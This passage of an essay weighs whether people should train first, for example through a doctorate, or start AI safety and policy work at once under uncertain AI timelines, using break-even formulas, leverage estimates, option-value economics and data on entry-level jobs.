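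AI arriving in 2027 loses value mainly because fast progress could give one company or government an overwhelming lead. AI arriving in 2045 loses value mainly because China is more likely to be ahead by then, which both authors think would make a tiny group more likely to take control.

These numbers are weak evidence. The authors call several of them "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked 2027 first on another day. Before they did the calculation, they had expected the latest dates to do best. Their totals also differ by a factor of about four, so they agree on the ranking of 2035 but not on how good the future is likely to be.

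Even if these estimates are right, they change the case for early work less than they seem to, because they measure the value of the future and not the value of anyone's work. They imply that cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if advanced AI arrives in 2035 does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives in 2027. If a person's work would remove three times as much risk in the 2027 case, it would still be at least twice as valuable in that case. If the person would still be in training in 2027 and would remove no risk, their work would do no good in that case, however valuable the future is.

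Forethought's answer depends on the type of work and on whether someone is contributing time or money. For preventing takeover, MacAskill and Taylor think leverage is highest if AI comes in two to ten years. People who already know the field and can start at once should focus on scenarios near the early end of that range. Funders should focus nearer the late end, because money is hard to spend well until there are enough organisations and trained people to use it. If progress is slower, funders may also have time to hire large numbers of AI workers roughly as capable as humans.

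For work to improve the future if there is no takeover, the paper tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where advanced AI is more than ten years away, mainly because takeover seems less likely then. That advantage may be small. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding takeover if advanced AI comes early and an 80% chance if it comes late. The same improvement is then worth a third more in the late scenario (80/60), but the advantage disappears if people can achieve only three-quarters as much by then. The paper leaves open whether they could achieve more or less. It predicts that they will have better understanding and more resources but less influence, because today's AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies and could lose those ties if a government or China takes the lead.

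Greenblatt finds this the most persuasive objection to his view. He is very unsure, but he currently doubts that a large share of the field's work should go to improving the future in this way. He also doubts that such work has more leverage at later dates.

### A person whose ability is still rising

A new graduate can't do much about AI that arrives in 2029, however much leverage she would have if she were ready. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd says that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Her ability rises over time while her leverage falls, and the best year to aim for is "where those two cross".

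Taken literally, that can't be right. Ability and leverage have different units, so someone could make the curves cross in any year by changing the scale. What matters is their product. If *A* is ability and *L* is leverage, *A* × *L* keeps rising as long as ability gains a larger percentage each year than leverage loses, and it peaks when the two percentages are equal. (With whole-year steps the match is slightly uneven. It takes a 25% gain to make up for a 20% loss, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.)

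Under Cotton-Barratt's first model, if leverage is inversely proportional to the total work done and that total grows by 25% a year, leverage falls by 20% a year. MacAskill and Taylor use growth of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of their note, bases this range on two figures. Todd estimates that membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and committed money grew by about 24% a year once they exclude the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

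The numbers in the rest of the example are invented. Suppose the graduate's ability grows by 50% a year for three years, 30% a year for the next three, and 15% a year after that. In ten years she would be 13 times as able, which is near the bottom of Todd's range. A senior official who already has most of the contacts and authority she will ever have would improve by only 5% a year. Every quantity in the table starts at 1.

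| Years until AI arrives | Leverage | Graduate's ability | Graduate's product | Official's ability | Official's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.4 | 1.73 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 13.0 | 1.39 | 1.63 | 0.17 |

The graduate's work would do the most good if AI arrived in six years, and the official's if it arrived immediately. The official may well be 50 times as able as the graduate today, but that would multiply every figure in her column by 50 without changing which arrival date gives the highest one.

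The graduate's best year depends heavily on how fast the field grows. If total work grows by 10% a year, her product is still rising after ten years, but if it grows by 40%, her best year is only three years away. Growth of 40% is quite possible, since the number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations grew by about that much each year between 2022 and 2025, from roughly 400 to roughly 1,100. These counts are rough and leave out many researchers elsewhere. The official's best year is the earliest one at all three growth rates.

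Each of them still has to weight these products by how likely each date is. The graduate's product is only about 12% higher for six years than for three, so she should prepare for three if she thinks three is over 12% more likely than six. The official should aim for the later date only if she thinks six years is at least about 1.7 times as likely as three. So the graduate's choice between those two dates depends mostly on her forecast, while the official can disagree with most forecasters and still make the same choice.

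Todd similarly suggests that younger people lean towards medium-length scenarios, and that established people, who have less career capital left to gain, can focus much more on short ones. Delaney also thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should plan for an earlier arrival than school pupils should, even if they all agree about when advanced AI is likely to come. For the field as a whole, he tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. In Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026, that date was around the start of 2029.

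Leverage may not keep falling as timelines lengthen, however. Kokotajlo asked about this on the forum LessWrong in 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, and one answer was that the work could also be neglected if timelines are very long. If AI progress stalled for years, people might lose interest and dismiss those who had warned about it. The few who stayed would then each have more leverage than someone working on the problem in the more crowded middle years.

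### What a person can check

The field's growth is the easiest premise to check, because anyone can count organisations, staff and job applicants each year. These counts are more useful to the graduate if they cover the kind of work she plans to do, since one specialism can fill up while another stays almost empty.

Like the freshman, she can estimate how much her ability would grow on each path by asking people who took it three, six and ten years ago. She should include some who dropped out, or she will hear only from people who succeeded. She could also test Greenblatt's claim that early work transfers well by looking at safety research or policy proposals written several years ago for the systems of that time and seeing how much of it people still use.

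Nobody can check the assumption of logarithmic returns in the same way, because that would require knowing how hard the problem is. MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of the future's value are even harder to check, though each year brings evidence about one input, China's chance of taking the lead. If a person's choice changes only when she changes one of these numbers, she has little reason to leave a job that suits her for one that doesn't.

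## When is it worth spending years on training first?

The graduate in the last example became more able while she worked. Someone who trains full-time gives up at least part of the good she could have done in those years, and has to make up for it afterwards without knowing how long she will have. The break-even multiplier is how many times more effective the training must make her to offset that loss. The final-year student would still have to estimate how much more effective a doctorate would actually make her.

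### If the time horizon is known

Suppose a person's work can matter for *H* years and the training takes *T* of them. If she starts work now and does one unit a year, she does *H* units in total. If she trains first, she works for *H* − *T* years at *m* units a year. The two totals are equal when

*m* = *H* / (*H* − *T*).

To break even, five years of training must make her 1.33 times as effective on a 20-year horizon, twice as effective on a ten-year one and 3.5 times on a seven-year one. On a five-year horizon, no gain would be large enough.

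Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost year after "roughly four or five years", and so is worth taking even on a five-year horizon. That is slightly too generous. Over five years, someone who trains first does four years of work at 1.2 times their original productivity, which produces 4.8 years' worth of output, compared with 5 if they had started work at once. To break even, they need a six-year horizon, or a 25% productivity gain on a five-year one.

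Training that takes *T* years and raises effectiveness by a fraction *g* breaks even *T*(1 + *g*)/*g* years after it starts. A year of training that makes someone 50% more effective therefore breaks even at the end of the third year. Todd thinks many people could gain more than 20% in a year, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. If he is right, his advice still holds.

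### If the time horizon is unknown

Nobody knows *H*, so a more realistic model is one in which the window for useful work closes at a random time, with a constant rate *r* per year. The chance that it stays open for *t* years is then e^(−*rt*). A window that is still open has about a 9.5% chance of closing in the next year if *r* is 0.1, and about a 22% chance if *r* is 0.25.

Someone who starts work now can expect 1/*r* years of useful work, which is ten years at a rate of 0.1. Someone who trains first has only an e^(−*rT*) chance of finishing in time. If she does finish in time, she too can expect 1/*r* years, because under a constant rate the window is no likelier to close later than it is now. The training therefore only has to make up for the chance of finishing too late:

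*m* = e^(*rT*).

For five years of training, this gives 1.65 at a rate of 0.1 and 3.5 at a rate of 0.25.

Most people have a median date in mind rather than a rate, so the same formula can be written as 2^(*T*/median), where the median is the number of years until there is an even chance that the window has closed. Ord's median for transformative AI is about 12 years away, so someone who thinks her work will stop mattering once it arrives needs five years of training to make her 2^(5/12), or 1.33, times as effective. Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. Someone who treated that as the end of useful work, which Greenblatt does not, would need a multiplier of about 2.3 for the same five years.

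Real forecasts have long tails, so a person who gets through the next few years may then have a long time to work, which lowers the multiplier. To calculate the multiplier for any forecast, she can divide the average number of working years she would have if she started now by the average number she would have left after training. For Levin's master's degree, with arrival dates of 2028, 2033 and 2036, the multiplier is 1.46, so a 40% gain fell just short.

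Training has to increase the student's effectiveness more if her leverage falls while she trains. If the total work on a problem grows by 25% a year and each person's contribution counts for proportionally less, a five-year delay divides the value of her work by about 3. At a rate of 0.1, the training would then have to make her 5 times as effective, instead of 1.65 times. This penalty disappears if her work mainly attracts more work, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. Before committing to five years of training, the student therefore needs to consider whether the field's growth will make her less useful.

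### Work done during training

The discussion so far has assumed that the trainee produces nothing until she finishes. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, objected to applying that assumption to doctorates in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023). He began with a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, which gave a 91% chance that artificial general intelligence had not already arrived and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. A six-year delay would therefore leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, and the training would have to make the person a bit more than twice as effective to make up for the delay.

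He thought this was the wrong way to see a doctorate, which resembles an entry-level research job more than extra years of school. He mentioned the thesis of the alignment researcher Alex Turner and a paper that Collin Burns published in the second year of his doctorate. If a trainee produces a fraction *f* of what she would have produced at work, the multiplier becomes

*m* = 1 + (1 − *f*)(e^(*rT*) − 1).

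If you produce half your normal output while training, the five-year figure falls from 1.65 to 1.32 at a rate of 0.1, and from 3.5 to 2.2 at a rate of 0.25.

Two outstanding students don't show that half is typical. Lawsen himself notes that American doctorates often begin with a year or two of classes, and that a student may not work on anything relevant to AI safety. But a job taken instead would have slow years too. Lawsen wrote in the comments that a doctorate replaces a person's most junior years of work rather than delaying every later year.

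Suppose that five years in the policy job would make the final-year student 1.5 times as useful as when she started. At a rate of 0.1 and half output, the doctorate would have to make her 1.82 times as useful as she is now, which is only 1.22 times as useful as the job would have made her. The fair comparison is with how useful she would be in 2032 if she took the job, so the doctorate needs to give her a smaller advantage than the simple formula suggests.

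The title of Lawsen's post is still too strong. At half output, shortening the median from 25 years to 20 raises the five-year multiplier only from 1.07 to 1.09, but shortening it from ten years to four raises it from 1.21 to 1.69. One commenter similarly accepted his conclusion for long timelines but not for people who give AI a large chance of arriving within ten years. Another suggested that shorter timelines should raise the personal fit someone needs before starting a doctorate, and these figures give an idea of how much.

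Readers also pointed out that the field is growing and that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. Lawsen replied that people working just before AGI will have a much better picture of it. He added that if growth comes mainly from newcomers who need direction, experienced researchers could become more useful as the field grows. Someone who expects a doctorate to prepare her to lead research therefore has some reason to apply a smaller growth penalty than the factor of 3 above.

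### When AI erodes the skill

Training may also lose value because AI learns to do what the person trained for. Her advantage over her untrained self is *m* − 1. If it fades at a rate *d* once she starts work, the total benefit shrinks by a factor of *r*/(*r* + *d*), so the advantage has to start out larger by the inverse of that factor. The full formula is

*m* = 1 + (1 − *f*)(e^(*rT*) − 1)(1 + *d*/*r*).

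With *r* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.2, the last bracket equals 3. Five years of training with no output must then make her 2.95 times as effective at first, compared with 1.65 times if there were no fading. The table gives the multiplier for two lengths of training, and the last two columns include fading at 20% a year.

| Training | Closing rate | No output | Half output | No output, skill fades | Half output, skill fades |
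|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.10 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 2.17 | 1.58 |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 2.95 | 1.97 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 3.49 | 2.25 | 5.48 | 3.24 |

Fading would matter even if the window never closed. As *r* approaches zero, the formula approaches 1 + (1 − *f*)*dT*. If the advantage faded at 20% a year, five years of full-time training would still have to double a person's effectiveness to be worthwhile.

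That matters for people who doubt that AI will cause sudden change. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, but the jobs of the future will be radically different. Someone who agrees should use a low closing rate and a high fading rate, and may find that long training looks no better than before.

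Her advantage could also start to fade before she graduates. A skill that loses value at 20% a year keeps 37% of its advantage after five years, so a student who judges a specialism by its value today could badly overrate it. But AI makes some skills more valuable. If her advantage grows by 5% a year, *d* is −0.05 and the five-year multiplier at a rate of 0.1 falls from 1.65 to 1.32, the same drop as if she worked at half output throughout her training.

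### The dispute over doctorates and other slow projects

Ord is the best-known defender of slow projects. He estimates that a new book would keep 80% of its value, which amounts to a multiplier of 1.25. He writes in Forethought that he nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close. He now counts it among the best things he has done. He later ruled out writing another book for the same reason, but now thinks he gave that reason too much weight.

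His list of slow projects that may still be worthwhile includes doctorates, major career changes, founding a research field and rising through a government or other large organisation. He guesses that when a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. People's best options are often several times better than their second best, so the best option can stay ahead even if AI timelines favour faster options by a factor of 2 or 3.

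Ord's examples are good, but they are all successes. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago Ord had to ask Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant, and the field now employs hundreds of people. Both grew because each person who joined could recruit others. A doctorate doesn't grow this way, so any multiplier has to come from what one person learns.

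An essay on policy careers from August 2026 takes the opposite side. Its author thinks AI will probably be able to do all of AI research within about four years, with perhaps a 10% chance that it could within one, and considers a six-year doctorate indefensible for anyone who takes that forecast seriously. The author expects most of a person's impact to come in a few short, unpredictable periods when policy can suddenly change, as in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many questions in AI policy are so new that no one has more than a couple of years' head start, and the author has seen people go from knowing very little to leading a niche in 12 months.

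The arithmetic is less one-sided than the essay. If the window has even odds of closing within four years, six years of training must multiply your later output by 2^(6/4), or 2.8, to make up for producing nothing in the meantime. The multiplier falls to 1.9 if you work at half output while training. Both are high, but some doctorates could reach them, especially those that lead to research jobs few people get any other way. The essay assumes that a doctoral student does nothing useful until she graduates, which Lawsen disputes. It also advises readers to study the people who rose fastest, but studying them reveals little about how many tried the same and failed.

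The argument is much more convincing for policy than for research. If someone can reach the front of a subject with a year of reading and talking to people, a doctorate has to do more for her than that year and five more on the job would. The author also grants that some of the people who mattered in 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans. Slow preparation can be worthwhile if the person is already in place when a crisis comes.

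Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who helped invent the diffusion models behind many image generators, recounts in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025) that a graduate student told him AGI was about three years away. Later in the same conversation, the student described plans to finish a doctorate in two years, find a postdoc and then apply for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein complained that the student believed the forecast when talking about AI but ignored it when making life plans.

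Sohl-Dickstein warns against spending two years on a project that a newer model could do in three days by the end of that time. More exactly, his slides say that a project should take less time than the characteristic timescale of AI's exponential progress. If AI doubles the speed of a piece of research every year, that timescale is 1/ln 2 years, or about 17 months, so a two-year project is too long. Someone who waited six months and then used the better tools would finish after about 23 months, a month before someone who started immediately with the old ones.

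But this assumes that the person who started at once never changes tools. If she adopts each new model as it appears, she gains nothing by waiting. His rule is therefore a good reason to avoid work that later models will make worthless, such as the image features researchers used to design by hand, but a much weaker reason not to enrol in a doctorate. A doctorate made up of several short projects, each chosen based on what current models can do, would follow his rule.

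Sohl-Dickstein advises people to join fast, focused collaborations and pick problems where better AI makes the work more valuable. He thinks this advice is probably right, though he finds it "horrifying" that it discourages open-ended exploration. He also argues that AI has made every career risky, so people should choose the option with the most upside instead of the one that feels safe. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works at a leading AI company and tells academics that he left academia for a reason. But he advises those who stay to do work that only a university allows.

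In a 2023 essay, one writer defended slow careers from personal experience. They had left a doctorate at 23 after a few months, burnt out, and worked in hospitality for almost a year. They then did a second doctorate and were about to start a policy job at 30. The writer thought they would not have got that job without the doctorate and the maturity they gained along the way, but also called doctorates a slow way to build career capital.

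A first-year economics doctoral student replied that if AGI was ten years away, spending half of that time on a degree was questionable. Over a fixed ten years, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to make up for the time it took. That is a fair objection to the timetable, but the essay also shows that the formula can overestimate how much someone would get done by starting work right away. Someone who isn't ready for a demanding job won't do a full unit of work in it each year, and pushing herself into one may waste more time than it saves.

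These writers mostly have different kinds of doctorate in mind, so the student can settle part of the dispute by finding out whether the jobs she wants require one, how soon people in the research group she would join publish work that others in AI safety use, and how long they take to finish. If her output is halved during the doctorate and the rate is 0.25, a three-year doctorate needs a multiplier of 1.6 to break even and a six-year one needs 2.7. Lawsen thinks that if she could go straight into the work she wants without a doctorate, starting one before checking this would be a mistake.

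### Which skills keep their value

To guess whether an advantage will fade or grow, the student needs to know how AI will affect the skill. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of Todd's book, offers four tests. Todd suggests looking for skills that are valuable today and pass at least two.

- **The skill is hard to automate.** Work is harder to automate when success is difficult to measure and takes a long time to show, as in directing research or building an organisation. People may also insist on a human because someone has to bear legal responsibility, or because they prefer the human touch.
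- **AI needs the skill, or makes it more useful.** When AI can solve more scientific problems, for example, it matters more which ones people give it.
- **People would use far more of what it produces if the price fell.** Cheaper taxis led people to take many more rides, but nobody will file more tax returns because filing has become cheap.
- **It is hard for others to learn.** Customers may always want human waiters, but many people can become one quickly, which holds down pay. Electricians take longer to train, and in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, their wages are 37% above the national average.

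Automating part of a job can increase employment in it for years before reducing it. Cash machines cut the number of clerks in a typical American bank branch from 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades until online banking reduced it. The number of radiologists has also grown even though AI is good at interpreting images, which takes up only about a third of their time. In the formula, *d* can be negative for years and then turn sharply positive, and nobody is good at predicting when that will happen.

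The fourth test conflicts with the break-even calculation, because a skill that takes others eight years to learn will also take the student eight years. Training for that long would need a multiplier of 2.2 at a rate of 0.1, and 7.4 at a rate of 0.25. Todd calls eight years of medical school a much riskier choice than it used to be. Scarcity is also a better guide to wages than to impact. For someone who wants to do good, the best choices are skills she can learn faster than most people because they suit her.

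The machine learning doctorate does well on all four tests if it teaches her to choose research questions and judge results, but badly on the first if it mostly teaches her to write code and run experiments. The policy job depends on trust, legal responsibility and knowing how government works. Todd expects these to hold their value for a while, because citizens will want humans to make the decisions.

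The first test is the one that AI progress weakens. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), which reports on a June 2026 version of Sohl-Dickstein's talk, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown about tenfold in less than a year, faster than he had predicted. A skill that is safe only because the work takes a long time may not stay safe throughout a doctorate.

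### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The best evidence that AI is already reducing the value of some training comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, and they remained when technology firms were excluded.

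*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same team's August update, puts the gap at 19% and finds no widespread loss of jobs. A relative gap that large can arise even if few young people lost work. For example, the gap would be about 19% if employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 120 while young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 97.

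*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for the same pattern in public data, including a national household survey up to September 2026, and also finds a relative decline concentrated among the youngest workers. But in one comparison, the result did not stand out from those the paper found after reassigning the exposure scores among jobs in the same broad sector. So it is unclear how much of the decline comes from AI and how much from other problems in those sectors.

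Unemployment figures look less worrying. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

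Both findings can be true, because graduates who can't get a junior programming job may take another kind of job. That would reduce the number of workers in the payroll records of exposed occupations without raising the unemployment rate. So the evidence supports a moderate decline in entry-level jobs in some careers. It doesn't show that experienced people's skills are already losing value, which is what a high *d* would mean for someone who has finished her training.

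People learn much of their trade in entry-level jobs, so a squeeze on those jobs would make it harder to learn by working. It would also mean that people give up less working time by training, since they might otherwise spend a long time looking for a job. Someone who would need a year to find useful work loses only four years of it by training for five, and at a rate of 0.1 her multiplier falls from 1.65 to 1.49. The final-year student already has a job offer, so the full 1.65 applies to her. She may still face the squeeze after a doctorate, because she would look for her first job outside the university in 2032, when it may be worse.

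### How much AI research is left for people

For a doctorate in machine learning, the most relevant evidence is what AI already does in AI research. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, though this doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the work. Sohl-Dickstein's account of his own work at Anthropic is more concrete. Huxiu reports that by June 2026, Claude wrote most of his group's research code, and he hardly wrote or even read code himself. He would give it a broad question, have it produce charts and decide what to do next. A year earlier, he had to check every detail of what Claude produced.

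He still compared Claude to a very keen graduate student with clearly weak research intuition and judgement. He advised real graduate students to understand what their code does and to challenge the model's results, even if they no longer write each line. He also told them to write their own first drafts, because people work out what they think by writing. Students who leave this work to a model may save time but fail to learn the skills that were supposed to justify the doctorate.

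Todd argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that partial automation makes the remaining human work in AI research more valuable, because that work becomes the bottleneck. Engineers told him they were busier than before, since each now manages a team of AI agents that produce code faster than people can review it. Sohl-Dickstein expects demand for the best people in many fields to be enormous for a time, then drop to almost nothing.

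If they are right, the advantage from a machine learning doctorate would grow for some years and then collapse, so the student would gain most by finishing before then. Todd cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. By then she would be only a few months into her second year. If she accepts Clark's forecast, she has reason to prefer a programme in which she does useful research from the start, because she will probably have little more than a year before AI can do the work too.

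## What is keeping options open worth, and what does it cost?

The final-year student could also put off the decision. A year in a general software job might keep both paths open, or the university might hold her place while she tries government. She would gain option value, which is the extra expected value of being able to choose after learning more instead of choosing now. Economists first worked out how to calculate it for decisions about land and roads.

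### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when it makes sense to build on wild land. An owner can preserve the land this year and still build next year, but can't bring the wilderness back after building. If the owner will know more next year about what the land is worth preserved or built on, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a proposed ring road through public forests around Paris. He argued that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

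Two decades later, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the idea as a short formula. For two options A and B, it comes to

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E stands for expected value. The first term is what a person can expect if she learns which future she is in and then picks the better option. The second is what she can expect if she picks now, using the averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who receives news can always ignore it.

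Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms. To use invented figures, suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building it now makes an expected profit of $100. If the firm waits a year, it can build if the price rises, for a profit of $650, and do nothing if the price falls. Its expected profit is then $325, or about $295 in today's money, which is nearly three times the profit from building now.

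The firm is in an unusually good position to wait because it will learn the price for certain within a year and nobody will take its place in the meantime. A person choosing a career usually gets worse information and faces more competition.

### The same calculation for two careers

Suppose the student thinks she is equally likely to be suited to policy or to research. In the policy job, she would achieve 10 if she suits policy and nothing if she doesn't. With the doctorate, she would achieve 8 if she suits research and nothing if she doesn't. If she chooses now, she can expect 5 on average from the job and 4 from the doctorate, so she takes the job.

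If she could find out for certain which path suits her, she would expect 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9. No trial is that reliable, so suppose a short placement points to the right path 70% of the time. When it points to policy, the job is worth 7. When it points to research, the doctorate is worth 5.6 and the job only 3, so she switches to the doctorate. Her average is then 6.3, and the option value is 1.3.

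A placement that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing to her, because she would take the job whatever it showed. Even when it points to research, the job is worth 4.5 and the doctorate 4.4. The placement can change her decision only if it is right more than five times in nine, or about 56% of the time.

| How often the placement is right | Expected value of choosing afterwards | Option value | Largest share of the payoff worth giving up to wait |
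|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 5.4 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 70% | 6.3 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 44% |

The last column matters because waiting usually means giving something up. If waiting reduces what she later achieves by a fifth, the 70% placement leaves her with 5.04, barely more than the 5 she could have had at once.

Economists use "option value" for two slightly different quantities. Fisher argued that they are equivalent, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates them. The environmental version measures what learning adds for someone who waits. With the one-fifth cost, the student would have 4 if she waited and learned nothing, so the placement adds 1.04. The investment version, which she needs for deciding whether to wait, measures what waiting adds after subtracting its cost, which is 0.04.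 If waiting cost 30%, the placement would still add 0.91 by the first measure, but she would end up with 4.41 and should have chosen at once.

### When waiting is worth it

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if there is also an opportunity to learn, as the OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis. For the student, waiting makes sense only if useful information arrives in time, her options are still open when it does, and it could change her choice.

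News about when transformative AI will arrive tends to come too late to be useful, as Ord's warning against waiting for certainty suggests. He writes for Forethought that by the time we are certain, it will be too late for anything but "the most knee-jerk responses". The student doesn't need certainty, though, and the 70% placement wouldn't give her that either. Partial news does arrive, but Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed widely about dates after the news of late 2026. A student who had waited a year for that news would know that early dates had become more likely, but she would still have to choose under deep uncertainty.

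She can learn about personal fit much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan*, a chapter of its 2026 guide, suggests looking for a next step that could show a plan won't work. For instance, someone who wants to be a biotechnology researcher will probably need a doctorate, and can find out fairly quickly how realistic that is by applying.

How long it makes sense for her to wait depends on how fast her window for useful work is closing. At the rate of 0.1 a year from the training formula, she could wait up to 2.3 years for the 70% placement. At a rate of 0.25, the limit is about 11 months. These limits assume she does nothing useful while she waits. If she does half as much good during a year's wait as she would have done on her best path, the wait is worth about 5.5 even at the higher rate, which favours trying out work that is useful in itself.

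Waiting is also worth less if an offer might lapse. Suppose waiting has no other drawback, but the government department might give the job to someone else, leaving her with only the doctorate. Waiting for the 70% placement still beats choosing now as long as the chance of losing the job is below 57%. If both offers would lapse together, leaving her with nothing, the limit falls to 21%.

Career options lapse in several ways. Some government fellowships recruit only recent graduates. An academic career usually has to begin soon after a doctorate, so 80,000 Hours, in an older page titled *Why and how to keep your options open*, advises people to test other careers before or during the degree instead of afterwards. A credential, such as the master's degree in Levin's example, also counts for less the more years someone has worked since earning it.

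AI could also make the job that looks most flexible today less flexible while a person is in it. Someone who takes a general job to keep her options open relies on employers still wanting general skills when she leaves. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, another chapter of the 2026 guide, puts standard junior office roles among the easiest for AI to replace, and the payroll evidence on young workers suggests the same.

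Finally, the news has to be strong enough to overturn the student's current view. If she were 90% sure that she suited policy, a placement would have to be right about 92% of the time before a bad result should send her to the doctorate. A placement that was right only 70% of the time couldn't change her choice, so it would waste her time. Similarly, if someone would take the policy job under both Kokotajlo's forecast and Erdil's, waiting to see which is right wouldn't help them make this decision.

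### Which steps can a person undo?

The easier a step is to undo, the less she needs to learn before taking it. The table lists steps from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a judgement based partly on 80,000 Hours' advice about each kind of work, and the details of a particular offer can easily change it.

| Step | How easy it is to undo | What it keeps open | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
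| General technical job | Very easy; most people can leave within weeks | Technical work in many sectors, start-ups, further study | AI may take over the skills |
| Consulting | Easy on paper, harder once a person is used to the salary | Corporate jobs and moves into the social sector | The skills may be too generic for specialist work |
| Government post | Easy to leave, sometimes hard to re-enter | Policy jobs, think tanks, politics | Working for a politician ties a person to one party |
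| AI company job | Easy to leave, but its effects on the world may be permanent | Research, start-ups, roles that need inside knowledge of AI | The work may speed up dangerous systems |
| Degree | A student can leave, but part of a degree is worth much less than all of it | Careers that require it, and related fields | Years pass, and many doctoral students never finish |
| Founding an organisation | Hard once staff and funders depend on the founder | Varied skills, contacts and a reputation if it goes well | Most attempts bring the founder little |

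Some moves are much easier in one direction. According to the older page from 80,000 Hours, people move from consulting into the social sector more easily than the other way round. According to the 2026 guide, someone who has studied mathematics can move into economics, biology or machine learning, but people from those fields can't easily move into mathematics. When two steps look equally good, the student can start with the one that is harder to reach later.

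The degree row covers very different cases. An undergraduate degree opens a large share of the job market, while a doctorate in literature helps with little outside universities. The 2026 guide also cites a 2007 study in which only 56% of American doctoral students across several fields had finished within ten years of enrolling. A student who starts a doctorate to keep her options open therefore runs a real risk of leaving without it.

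People who leave a doctorate early may lose little by it. Bilal Chughtai, one of the guide's examples, accepted a place on a cosmology doctorate because he wasn't sure what else to do, and left after a week. He took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side, and after several fellowships joined Google DeepMind to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Some years later he applied for doctorates again, this time in machine learning. He lost very little by starting the cosmology degree because he left so quickly. Four years in, he would have lost far more by leaving, though he would also have been closer to finishing.

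Someone who takes a job at a leading AI company can later resign, and she will probably leave with more savings and a better knowledge of AI than when she joined. But she can't undo whatever she contributed to making dangerous systems arrive sooner, which is why 80,000 Hours treats these jobs as a harder question than other technical jobs. Arrow and Fisher's landowner faces the same kind of irreversibility, because selling the land later doesn't undo the damage.

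Founding an organisation is at the bottom of the table, but it can lead to more options than any of the safer steps. Todd thinks that if he had known about career capital when he co-founded 80,000 Hours, he might have gone into investing instead and been worse off, because he learned more and met more interesting people by founding the charity. Most founders do less well. The guide cites a study of mainly American start-ups with venture capital, in which nearly 75% of founders received nothing when their company was sold or closed, although the average was $5.8 million.

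People can often make a large step easier to reverse. Bill Gates had made sales before he considered dropping out of Harvard, and he negotiated a year's leave, so he could have gone back if Microsoft had failed. The student can ask for a similar arrangement. If the university will hold her place for a year and the government department won't hold its job, she can take the job first and still have the option to study.

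### The case against collecting options

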